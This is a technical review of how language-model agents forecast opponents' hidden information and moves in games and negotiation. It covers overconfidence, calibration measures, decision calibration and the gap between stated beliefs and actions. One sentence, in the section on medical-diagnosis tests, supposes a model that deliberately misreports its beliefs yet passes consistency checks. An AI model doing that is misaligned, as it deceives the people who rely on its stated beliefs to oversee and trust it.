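A bad forecast does the most harm when the agent is confident in it and acts on it. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) measured this with a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model being tested chose a move and listed the squares where the opponent's royal piece might be, with a probability for each. The opponent was a fixed chess program, and the software logged every transfer.

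Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the main model in the study, made 62 captures on squares where it had put the probability of finding the royal piece at 50% or more, and one of them took the piece. A calibrated forecaster would have averaged at least 31. Results were similar in two separate batches of games, with 0 of 22 correct in the first and 1 of 40 in the second.

Joshi also tested four other configurations, two of which were the same model with different limits on the length of its output:

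| Configuration | Correct high-confidence captures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3% to 8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0% to 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 4,096 tokens | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9% to 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 16,384 tokens | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5% to 78.5% |

In the first three rows, the whole interval is below 50%, so those configurations were overconfident. The last two had too few captures to tell whether they were. The ordering suggests that stronger models do better, but most of the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. Allowing Gemini 3 Flash to reason more changed its rate by 11 points, nearly as much as the gap between GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

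Captures are also a skewed sample, because a piece that the model can capture is less likely than average to be the royal one. Joshi therefore scored the listed squares on every turn once a transfer became possible. Flash-Lite's Brier score was still worse than that of a uniform guess over the opponent's remaining pieces, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second.

Once a transfer was possible, none of the predictors Joshi tried reliably beat the uniform guess, not even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. The opponent's transfers happened at nearly random times, which left little to predict. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether these models can infer hidden facts, but much stronger evidence of overconfidence, because a forecaster with no useful information should spread its probability over many pieces.

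Flash-Lite did not seem to use its list of candidate squares when choosing captures. Of the 91 captures it made after listing at least two squares, 24 (26%) were on a listed square. Pairing captures and lists at random would have given about 29%. This isn't necessarily a fault, since most captures in chess are worth making for the material alone. The prompt also asked only for the leading candidates, so the model may have considered squares that it didn't list. In one game, it assigned probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares and none to a third, then captured on the third for ordinary tactical reasons and won because the royal piece happened to be there.

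Flash-Lite may be overconfident about everything. *ConfidenceBench* scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and ranked it last, with a Brier score of 0.367, compared with 0.103 for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Joshi replies that general overconfidence would spread the errors evenly, whereas about 99% of Flash-Lite's excess Brier score at captures came from high-confidence predictions. This reply is unconvincing because the Brier score squares each error, so a model that is sometimes confidently wrong will always get most of its penalty from those predictions.

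Models that developers screen on isolated positions are also likely to do worse in real games. Flash-Lite returned a usable move and forecast for 89% of isolated positions but only 61% of turns in complete games, and the rate fell as the games went on.

### Updating on an opponent's bets

Poker gives models more evidence to use than the little they had in chess, because an opponent's bets carry information about its cards, and a program can calculate how much. Ilanyan and Jain (2026), in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 stated beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B during two-player games. They compared these with two reference forecasts, one based only on the cards the model could see and one that also used the opponent's actions.

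The model changed its beliefs after the opponent acted, but it changed them about as much after an action that revealed almost nothing as after one that revealed a lot. The correlation between its updates and the correct ones was about 0.06, so the strength of the evidence explained less than 1% of the variation in the model's updates. The updates were also three to six times too large. Its beliefs ended up slightly closer to the forecast that ignored the opponent's actions than to the one that used them.

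The model also underestimated how common weak hands are, giving "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. An agent that acted on this estimate would often fold hands it should have played.

These results come from one model, released in 2024. The reference forecast also depends on the researchers' assumptions about the opponent's strategy, because interpreting a bet requires knowing which hands the opponent would bet. Sobotka and colleagues read the same model's beliefs from its internal activations and found nearly the opposite fault. Those beliefs were more accurate than the ones the model stated, but they changed too little in later rounds.

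*Instrumenting Failure* found similar trouble in three smaller models. Their stated beliefs were on average less accurate than the starting odds, and beat them in only 15 of 159 combinations of model, game, opponent and memory setting. Calibration depended on the game. All three models were better calibrated than a uniform guess in Kuhn poker, which has a single hidden card, but they were worse calibrated than a uniform guess in most of the combinations tested without memory.

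Giving these models a summary and transcript of recent hands moved their beliefs further from the study's reference beliefs. For Mistral-Nemo, the total variation distance rose from 0.29 to 0.36. This increase may not be a mistake, because the reference assumes an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy, and one of the four opponents always bet. A model that correctly adjusted its beliefs to that opponent would move away from the reference and score worse.

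### Predicting unfamiliar negotiators

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared two ways of using a language model to predict whether an unfamiliar agent would accept an offer, given up to 16 of that agent's earlier games. One was to ask the model directly, and the other was to ignore its answer and use its hidden states, or internal activations. In the bargaining games, two agents divided a sum of money that could shrink with each round of delay. In the negotiation games, they haggled over the price of an item.

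The unfamiliar agents were 91 programs that 34 student teams had written for a competition. All ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, with different prompts and rules. Each team's revised versions count as separate agents, so the sample has fewer than 91 independent designs.

The method works in four steps:

1. A small language model with 1 to 2 billion parameters reads the public state of the game and the conversation so far, in a prompt that ends just before the accept-or-reject answer.
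2. The program discards the answer and keeps the model's hidden state at that point.
3. It puts the hidden state into a table row, together with the current offer, the earlier offers and a numerical summary of the messages.
4. A predictor built for tables compares this row with up to 3,000 decisions by other agents and with the unfamiliar agent's own earlier decisions, then scores how likely the agent is to accept.

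For direct prompting, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the current game and the same earlier games and asked what the agent would do. The results with 16 earlier games are below. The measure is AUC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| Table without hidden states | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Table with hidden states | 0.831 | 0.852 |

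The table beat direct prompting even without the hidden states, and adding them gained another 4 to 5 points. But the hidden states could not replace the facts of the game, since in a related negotiation test they scored only 0.536 alone, while the offers and rules alone scored 0.827. The small model's own accept-or-reject answer scored even lower, at 0.464.

The comparison favours the tabular predictor in two ways. It could use thousands of decisions by other agents, which the direct prompt did not include, and the researchers had turned off Gemini's step-by-step reasoning to save money. In a small trial with ten agents, turning reasoning on raised the direct prompt's score in bargaining from 0.733 to 0.806 but lowered it in negotiation from 0.720 to 0.642. The tabular predictor with hidden states scored higher in both, at 0.881 and 0.750.

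Direct prompting was worst at predicting the size of an agent's next offer. In bargaining, it typically did worse than guessing that agent's average offer every time, even with 16 earlier games in the prompt. Adding hidden states to the table reduced the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473.

### Why AUC does not measure calibration

AUC is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen offer that the agent accepted a higher score than a randomly chosen offer that it rejected. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability doesn't change it.

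Suppose two predictors score four offers, of which the agent accepts the first two:

| | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | AUC | Brier score (one-component) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 90% | 80% | 20% | 10% | 1 | 0.025 |
| Predictor B | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 1 | 0.225 |

Both predictors rank the offers perfectly. But an agent relying on predictor B would give an offer that ends up rejected a 60% or 70% chance of success, and might take a risk that predictor A's forecasts would have revealed.

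A model's predictions can rank outcomes well and still be badly calibrated. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. The estimates averaged 62%, and the model settled nine, or 10%. Its estimates tended to be higher for the conjectures it settled (AUC 0.714), but their Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

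Shapira and colleagues report no calibration measure for the accept-or-reject predictions, so it is unclear whether the scores can be used as probabilities. A developer should replace each score with the observed frequency of the predicted outcome at that score before comparing it with a payoff threshold.

### How the studies differ

The studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest, because they set different tasks:

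| Study | Models that made predictions | What they predicted | How the researchers got the prediction | Could anything predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5.4 | The opponent's next action and its estimate of the player | Stated probabilities on recorded histories, and token probabilities in some tests | Yes, a trained predictor did well on the action |
| Joshi | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and four other configurations | Where the royal piece is | A list of squares in the same reply as the move | Not reliably, once a transfer was possible |
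| Ilanyan and Jain | Llama-3.1-70B | The opponent's cards | Stated beliefs during play | Partly, if the assumed strategy is right |
| *Instrumenting Failure* | Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters | Hidden cards, dice and moves | A separate call after the action | Partly, if the opponent plays the equilibrium |
| Shapira and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, and small models read through their hidden states | Whether the agent accepts, and its next offer | A direct question, or hidden states in a table | Yes, the table did well |

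The last column matters most for interpreting a bad score. In hide-and-seek and bargaining, other methods found patterns that the prompted models missed, so better inference would have helped. In the chess variant, the models' main mistake was claiming knowledge that nobody had.

Three of the five studies test models only on hidden facts, such as the opponent's cards. Knowing these facts is just one part of predicting a move. An agent that knows its opponent has a weak hand must still judge whether the opponent will fold or bluff.

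### Calibration on real-world questions

The newest models in these game studies are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both OpenAI and Google have released others since. More recent tests of calibration mostly use real-world questions, on which AI systems have improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

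The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar result on ForecastBench, where a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the median expert on questions taken from prediction markets. The comparison is indirect, because the experts last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024 and answered different questions. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent added that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer.)

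On the market questions, AI systems are given the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and none reliably beat it.

These scores are for complete forecasting systems, which do much more than ask a model for a forecast. Cassi's system searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) also applies a statistical correction for the models' biases.

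Without such help, recent models can still be poorly calibrated. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scientific evidence and asked how likely a claim was to hold up. About half the claims did. Both models could tell strong claims from weak ones better than chance, but their probabilities were far too low, so answering 50% every time would have earned a better Brier score. Telling them that half the claims were true helped only somewhat.

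The model that tried to settle open conjectures made the opposite mistake, giving probabilities that were far too high. A correction fitted to one task can therefore make forecasts worse on another.

Training affects calibration too. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that rewarding a model only for right answers can worsen its calibration even as its accuracy improves. Proper scoring rules make better rewards. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a model on several of these rules and tested them on 965 new real-world questions. Every version had a lower Brier score and calibration error than the original. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way that matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated.

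### How far this carries over to opponents' moves

Good results on public events are a reason to expect that language models can learn to give useful probabilities. They are weaker evidence of how well an agent will forecast in a game, where much of what helps a forecasting system is missing. An agent facing an unfamiliar opponent has no market prices or news coverage to use, and may have no record of the opponent's past behaviour. If the opponent reacts to the agent, its past behaviour also becomes a poorer guide.

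A developer can replace some of this with decisions from similar opponents, as Shapira and colleagues did. Without any of the unfamiliar agent's own games to read, direct prompting predicted acceptance in negotiation no better than chance, scoring 0.486. The best version of the table, which learned from other agents' decisions, scored 0.808.

*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) compared language models' forecasts with market prices and found that the largest disagreements came from facts the models confidently misremembered. This common source of error should matter less in games, because the whole history of a short game fits in the prompt and the agent doesn't need to remember it. The problem returns in a long negotiation if the program replaces the record with the agent's own summaries.

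Training on real-world questions might fix only part of the problem. The study of scientific evidence found that training improved both calibration and the ability to distinguish strong claims from weak ones, but only the improvement in calibration carried over to new fields. If games work the same way, an agent trained on public events might stop assigning 90% to moves that happen 60% of the time, but still be unable to predict which opponents are about to yield.

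## From a forecast to an action

A probability forecast lets an agent work out what each of its own actions would earn on average. In the Press/Hold game, Press gains 4 points if the opponent yields and loses 10 if it resists. If the chance of yielding is p, Press averages:

4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10

Hold earns 1 point whatever the opponent does. Press earns 14p − 10 points on average, so it is better only if p is more than 11/14, or about 79%.

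### When a wrong probability costs points

Suppose the agent forecasts a 90% chance that the opponent will yield. The expected payoff from Press is then 2.6 points, so the agent presses. If the real chance is 70%, Press averages −0.2, which is 1.2 points worse than Hold. If the real chance is 85%, Press averages 1.9. This is less than the agent expected, but Press is still the right choice, so the forecast error didn't reduce its average payoff.

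Underconfidence can also lower the score. An agent that estimates the chance at 70% when it is really 85% will hold and give up 0.9 points a round.

A miscalibrated forecast therefore loses points only when it and the real probability fall on opposite sides of the 11/14 threshold. The average loss per round is then 14 times the distance between the real probability and 11/14.

An agent that treats the point prediction "yields" as certain presses whatever the threshold is. If its point prediction is the opponent's more likely action, it presses whenever the chance of yielding is above 50%, although it should press only above 79%. Against an opponent that yields 55% of the time, pressing loses an average of 2.3 points a round, while Hold would gain 1.

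An average calibration score can miss these costs because it counts a gap of a given size equally wherever it occurs. Four agents, each of which always gives the same forecast, show the difference:

| Agent says | Opponent yields | Calibration gap | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0 |
| 99% | 85% | 14 points | 0 |
| 80% | 75% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 90% | 70% | 20 points | 1.2 |

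The agent that says 80% has the smallest calibration error of the four, but two agents with much larger errors lose nothing.

### U-calibration, for agents with unknown payoffs

A good Brier score does not guarantee good decisions. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who is always certain and right 80% of the time about events that happen half the time. That forecaster's one-component Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%.

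Suppose someone uses these forecasts to bet. Betting that the event will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and betting against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9, so betting on the event is profitable whenever its chance is above 10%. A bettor who relies on the constant 50% forecast always bets on the event and earns 0.4 a round on average. A bettor who relies on the certain forecaster earns only 0.3, because the event still happens in 20% of the cases where the forecaster has ruled it out.

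The same thing can happen in the Press/Hold game. Suppose the opponent yields half the time, and a forecaster that is always certain is right 76% of the time, whether or not the opponent yields. Its Brier score is 0.24, again better than the constant forecast's. An agent that follows this forecaster earns 0.82 points a round, while an agent that follows the constant forecast always holds and earns 1.

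Each agent's payoffs amount to a proper scoring rule of their own. In the Press/Hold game, a forecast above 79% earns +4 or −10 depending on the outcome, and any lower forecast earns 1. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so a good average can hide a loss at the threshold that matters. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem.

*U-calibration* measures the most that any agent with bounded payoffs would lose by following the forecasts instead of acting only on how often the event happens overall. It suits a developer whose forecasts will serve many agents with different payoffs.

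Ordinary calibration is enough to keep this loss small. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the loss is never more than four times the calibration error. The Press/Hold game shows why the loss is limited. An agent loses points from a forecast error only if the threshold lies between the forecast and the real probability, so the real probability can't be further from the threshold than it is from the forecast. The loss is therefore at most 14 times the difference between the forecast and the real probability, and an agent whose forecasts are always within 2 percentage points of the truth can lose no more than 0.28 points a round.

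Ordinary calibration can also be stricter than necessary. If an agent forecasts 50.01% once and 49.98% once, an exact calibration test compares each value with a single outcome and records an error of about 50 points for both. Replacing both forecasts with 50% would change almost no decisions.

U-calibration has limits too. A forecaster who always repeats the overall average gets a perfect result, so the measure doesn't reward resolution. It also treats the opponent's moves as fixed, although a real opponent might have moved differently if the agent had acted differently. When the opponent has more than two actions, forecasts can be well calibrated for each action separately and still lead some agents to bad decisions.

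### Decision calibration, for a known set of choices

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines a test for forecasts that serve a particular set of decisions. Forecasts are *decision calibrated* if the average payoff they lead an agent to expect matches the average payoff it gets. This must hold for every set of payoffs the developer wants to cover, and for every decision rule that would be optimal under one of them. An agent then knows its average payoff in advance and can't raise it by switching to another of those rules.

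To run the test for one agent, the developer groups the forecasts by the action they recommend. In the Press/Hold game, forecasts above 79% go in one group and the rest in another. Suppose the forecasts above 79% average 88%, but the opponent yields in only 72% of those rounds. The agent expects 2.32 points a round from Press and gets 0.08. (Grouping rounds by what the agent did, as in the previous check on risky actions, gives a different result if the agent sometimes ignores its forecasts.)

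Errors within a group can still cancel out. Suppose half the forecasts above the threshold give an 80% chance that the opponent yields when the real chance is 75%, and the other half give 95% when the opponent always yields. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 87.5%, so the group passes, but pressing on an 80% forecast loses half a point on average.

The full test detects this because it covers all possible payoffs for a given number of actions. In this game, that means trying every threshold, and a threshold of 90% would separate the two kinds of forecast. When the opponent has only two actions, passing at every threshold is the same as ordinary calibration. Decision calibration takes far less data to check than ordinary calibration of full probability forecasts if the opponent has many actions and the agent has few, because the data needed for ordinary calibration can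 grow exponentially with the number of opponent actions.

A common shortcut is to check only the probability of the most likely action. Zhao and colleagues show that this protects an agent that either names an answer or says "I don't know", and for which all wrong answers are equally bad. In rock-paper-scissors with 3 points for a win and −1 for a loss, the best response also depends on the probabilities of the other moves. If the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 45% and scissors 5%, the best response is paper. If the opponent instead plays paper 5% of the time and scissors 45%, the best response is rock, even though the most likely move and its probability are the same.

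Zhao and colleagues also give a method for correcting forecasts. It repeatedly finds the grouping with the largest average errors and shifts the forecasts to remove them. They tested it on images of skin lesions, with simulated decisions such as whether to treat. Before the correction, the losses were generally much larger than the forecasts implied. Afterwards, the actual and implied losses nearly matched, although the decisions improved only slightly.

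Finding the worst grouping is hard. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general, and Zhao and colleagues used an approximation. A developer who knows the agent's payoffs can avoid most of this search by checking the grouping those payoffs imply, then repeating the check with slightly higher and lower thresholds.

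### Models that predict well and play badly

These calculations assume that the agent acts on its forecast, which older language models often failed to do. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) had open-weight models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the best possible average was 1 point a round.

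When asked to predict the opponent's next move, LLAMA-2 70B, a model from 2023, was right 96.8% of the time. If it had always played the counter to its own prediction, it would have finished 0.05 points a round short of the best possible result, but it finished 0.97 points a round short, about the same as a player who chooses at random.

The high accuracy may not mean much, because anyone can predict this opponent by guessing that it will repeat its last move, and continuing repetitive text is what language models learn to do first. The version of LLAMA-2 70B trained to follow instructions was slightly less accurate, at 92.1%, but played slightly better.

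Models still lost points when they were given a prediction of their opponent's move. Mixtral 8x7B lost 0.64 points a round with its own predictions in the prompt, but would have lost only 0.12 if it had followed them. LLAMA-3 70B lost 0.24 points a round even when the prompt included the move its opponent was about to make. A simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs lost only 0.08.

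Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble reasoning over long prompts. In the prisoner's dilemma, LLAMA-3 70B's loss fell from 0.77 to 0.24 when the researchers removed the payoff table from a prompt that included the partner's next move.

Against an opponent that always made the same move, a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 played almost perfectly but predicted the opponent's move correctly only 64% of the time. It would have done worse by following its predictions.

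| Model | Game and opponent | Correct predictions | Loss per round if it had followed them | Actual loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMA-2 70B | Rock-paper-scissors, fixed move | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Rock-paper-scissors, fixed move | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | Rock-paper-scissors, fixed move | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | Prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat | 88.9% | 0.95 | 4.79 |

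(The prisoner's dilemma has a wider range of payoffs, so its losses are not comparable with the others.)

### The belief-action gap

Sobotka and colleagues measured this gap in the most detail, using probes. The internal beliefs that the probes recovered were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five tests.

Best-responding to those beliefs would have earned a higher payoff in about 95% of games, but that figure counts any improvement, however small. The baseline is the probabilities the model gave to its own actions, so a model that chose the best action 97% of the time would still count as falling short. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B achieved about a third of the possible improvement over random play, and best-responding to its internal beliefs would have gained 96% of the remaining improvement.

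Part of the cause was a preference for the letter A. The model often gave the best response to the internal belief a probability above 90% when that action was labelled A, but the probability was much lower on average and varied widely when it was labelled B. Listing B first didn't remove the preference. Sobotka and colleagues reduced it by writing the belief into the prompt, but payoffs didn't reliably improve. A developer can test for the same bias by swapping the labels and checking whether the agent's choices change.

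The prompt also told the models to reply with a single letter, so they had little opportunity to compare the expected payoffs in writing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before they answered, showed little of the letter bias.

Newer models have a smaller gap between their stated beliefs and their actions, at least in simple games. In 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games, GPT-5.4 mini would have got a higher payoff by best-responding to its stated beliefs. The full GPT-5.4 also chose well in hide-and-seek once it had the correct belief about its opponent.

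### Best responses in games with many levels of reasoning

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested four recent models on games in which each extra level of reasoning leads to a different move. In one game, each player chooses a number from 50 to 70 and earns that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for choosing exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 extra for choosing exactly 1 less. Someone who ignores the opponent picks 70. The best response to 70 is 68, the best response to 68 is 66, and so on.

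When the prompt described the opponent's level, the models' actions nearly always fitted the beliefs in their written reasoning. Their mistakes came from reasoning to the wrong depth. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to stop one level short when the task required more than four levels, although each step it wrote was a best response.

The models then had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even with the least random opponents, accuracy fell to between 10% and 18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring an opponent's level from its play is much harder for the models than reasoning from a description.

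However, some of this drop seems to come from the scoring. The past moves included random deviations, but only the best response to the opponent's usual move counted as correct. In the auction, both players pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12 points. Under the rule that generated the moves, an opponent whose usual bid is 5 bids 5 about 63% of the time, 6 about 23% and 7 about 9%. The answer scored as correct is 6, which earns about 3.0 points on average against this mixture, while 7 earns about 3.9. Between 78% and 90% of the models' auction answers were within one level of the answer scored as correct.

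The number game has a similar problem. At the deepest level, the opponent usually plays 52, so the test counts 50 as correct. The models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar interpret as falling back on the naive choice. But 70 was the better choice, earning 70 points on average against about 68.3 for 50. Choosing 50 earns more only if the opponent plays 52 more than 83% of the time, and its rule makes it do so about 76% of the time. Scoring 50 as correct repeats the Press/Hold mistake of choosing the best reply to the most likely move instead of to the full mixture of moves.

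### Testing beliefs without knowing the payoffs

Best-response tests require knowledge of what the agent is trying to maximise, which may be unclear outside games. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that doesn't require this. If the agent's stated probability reflects everything it knows about the outcome, its action should not help to predict the outcome among cases with the same stated probability.

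The agent in the earlier scoring example, which said 80% in every round but pressed in the wrong ones, would fail.

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to medical diagnosis. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They used four sets of cases and four model configurations: GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

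All 16 combinations failed because the action contained information about the patient's condition that the stated probability left out. Recalibrating the probabilities did not fix this. The amount left out was mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

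Rounding could explain some of these failures. If a model estimates 82% for one patient and 88% for another but reports 85% for both, its actions can differ between the two because it acts on the unrounded estimates.

A second test checks whether the model's choices shift consistently towards one kind of action as its stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and Llama 4 Scout clearly failed on one set of cases. The stated probabilities were therefore somewhat related to the models' choices, even though they left information out. Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the beliefs it states, because a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

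### People have the same gap

Riemer and colleagues argue that tests designed for people measure only prediction because researchers assume that people will act on their predictions. Experiments in economics suggest that this assumption is unsafe. In a 2008 study, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker had people play 14 games with three actions for each player and state how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was. On average, people failed to choose the action that was best given their own stated beliefs in almost half the games, compared with about two-thirds if they had chosen at random. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when they stated beliefs than when they chose actions.

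Both humans and language models show a mismatch between their beliefs and their actions, but the results come from different games, so we can't tell from them which has the larger gap.

### Scoring the forecast, the choice and the payoff separately

If the developer knows the opponent's real probabilities, they can see where an agent loses points by comparing three average payoffs: the best possible, the one from always following the agent's forecast, and the one the agent got. The first minus the second is the average number of points lost to bad forecasts. The second minus the third is the average number lost by not acting on the forecasts, and it can be negative.

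Suppose an agent always says there is a 90% chance of yielding but presses in only half the rounds, chosen at random. The effect of making it follow its forecast depends on the real chance:

| Real chance of yielding | Best possible payoff | Payoff from following the forecast | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Making the agent follow the forecast gains 0.8 points a round when the forecast is right, but loses 0.6 points when the real chance is 70%, because the agent's inconsistency was limiting the harm from its overconfidence. Consistency can also be easier to train than accuracy, as in Xie and colleagues' training run, which taught a model only to be consistent.

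Measuring inconsistency in points is better than counting how often the agent chose its best response, because a count gives small and large mistakes the same weight. An agent that forecasts 80% and holds gives up only 0.2 points by its own estimate, while one that forecasts 95% and holds gives up 2.3.

The calculation should also include later rounds if the opponent reacts to the agent's moves. In a long prisoner's dilemma match against tit-for-tat, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate and cooperates too is playing well, but it would fail a test that checks only whether its move maximizes its payoff in the current round.

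When the actions and payoffs are known, the simplest way to turn the model's forecast into an action is to have ordinary code calculate the best response. This removes arithmetic mistakes and bias toward particular labels. But every forecast on the wrong side of the threshold then leads to the wrong action, so the developer should check the forecasts that would lead to Press before the code acts on them.

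## What goes wrong when an agent acts on one inferred model

Code that calculates the best response depends on the forecast it receives, and many agents take that forecast from a single opponent model. Once such an agent has settled on "it gives way under pressure" or "it always defects", it acts as if this were a fact. Even if the model was a reasonable guess, this can fail in four ways, each of which leaves a different sign in the record. The agent may have dropped a doubt it had good reason to keep. The history may fit several models equally well. The agent's own moves may keep contrary evidence from appearing. An opponent that knows how the agent reasons may feed it a false pattern.

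### Discarded doubt

Suppose an agent in the Press/Hold game has three opponent models. Each gives a fixed chance of yielding, whatever the agent does:

| Opponent model | Weight | Chance of yielding | Average payoff from Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 50% | 95% | +3.3 |
| Firm | 30% | 40% | −4.4 |
| Stubborn | 20% | 30% | −5.8 |
| Weighted forecast | | 65.5% | −0.83 |

An agent that acts only on the likeliest model, "soft", presses and expects to earn 3.3 points. Averaged over all three models by the agent's own weights, Press loses 0.83 points, while Hold earns 1. Compared with holding, pressing gains 2.3 points against a soft opponent but loses 5.4 against a firm one and 6.8 against a stubborn one. "Soft" has a weight of 50%, and it would need about 72% before Press became the better choice, assuming the other two models kept their relative weights.

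For this round, the agent can base its decision on the averaged prediction of 65.5% instead of all three models. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) prove in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that a strategy earns the same average payoff against a weighted set of opponent strategies as against their weighted average.

The agent needs the separate weights again to update its forecast after the opponent moves. If the opponent yields, the weight of "soft" rises to 73% and the forecast to 79.0%, which is just enough to make Press the better choice. If the opponent resists, the weight of "soft" drops to 7% and the forecast to 40%. An agent that saved only "the opponent is soft" can't make either update. In this version of the game, an agent loses little by waiting, because it sees the opponent's choice whether it presses or holds.

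Some designs keep several models but still act on one at a time. One example is PS-BR, the sampling method in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026). At these weights, it would draw the "soft" model half the time and press whenever it did. That averages about 0.09 points a round, better than always acting on the top model but worse than always holding.

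Voting has a different weakness, because it counts the move each hypothesis predicts but ignores how likely that move is. *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) proposes Reflective Hypothetical Mind, a revision of Hypothetical Minds in which the best hypotheses vote on the next move when several have passed the validation threshold. Three models that put the chance of yielding at 60%, 65% and 70% would produce three votes for "yields", although Press loses points on average at each of those probabilities.

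To check whether an agent ignored its uncertainty about which model was right, a developer can look in the record for rounds where the leading model and the weighted forecast recommend different actions, and see which one the agent followed. If the agent never stored the rival models, the problem appears only later, as overconfidence. If the weights in the table are accurate, the opponent would yield in about two-thirds of the situations where the agent forecast a 95% chance of yielding.

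### Opponents that look the same

Weights help only if the evidence can move them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a *grim* strategy cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever. After a run of mutual defection, it looks the same as two other strategies:

| Opponent's strategy | Next move | Its reply if the agent now cooperates | Best response over a long game |
|---|---|---|---|
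| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Grim, after a defection | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Under all three strategies, another round of mutual defection is certain, so observing one does not favor any of them. An agent that starts the run with a weight of one-third on each strategy should still have the same weights a hundred rounds later. Its forecast of "defect" will have been right every time, with a perfect Brier score, so the scoring methods described earlier would not reveal that it cannot tell which of the three strategies it is facing.

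If both players have cooperated in every round so far, an agent also can't tell from the history whether its opponent always cooperates, plays tit-for-tat or plays grim. Defecting is the best response to an opponent that always cooperates, but it permanently ends cooperation with a grim player.

A longer history sometimes helps the agent identify its opponent's strategy. Tit-for-tat and grim both cooperate in the first round, while constant defection does not, so an agent that can still see that round can tell constant defection from the other two. Das and Dube showed their model only the last ten rounds, so later prompts left out the first round. However, even a long record of mutual defection can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim. The agent has to cooperate after a defection and see whether the opponent cooperates again.

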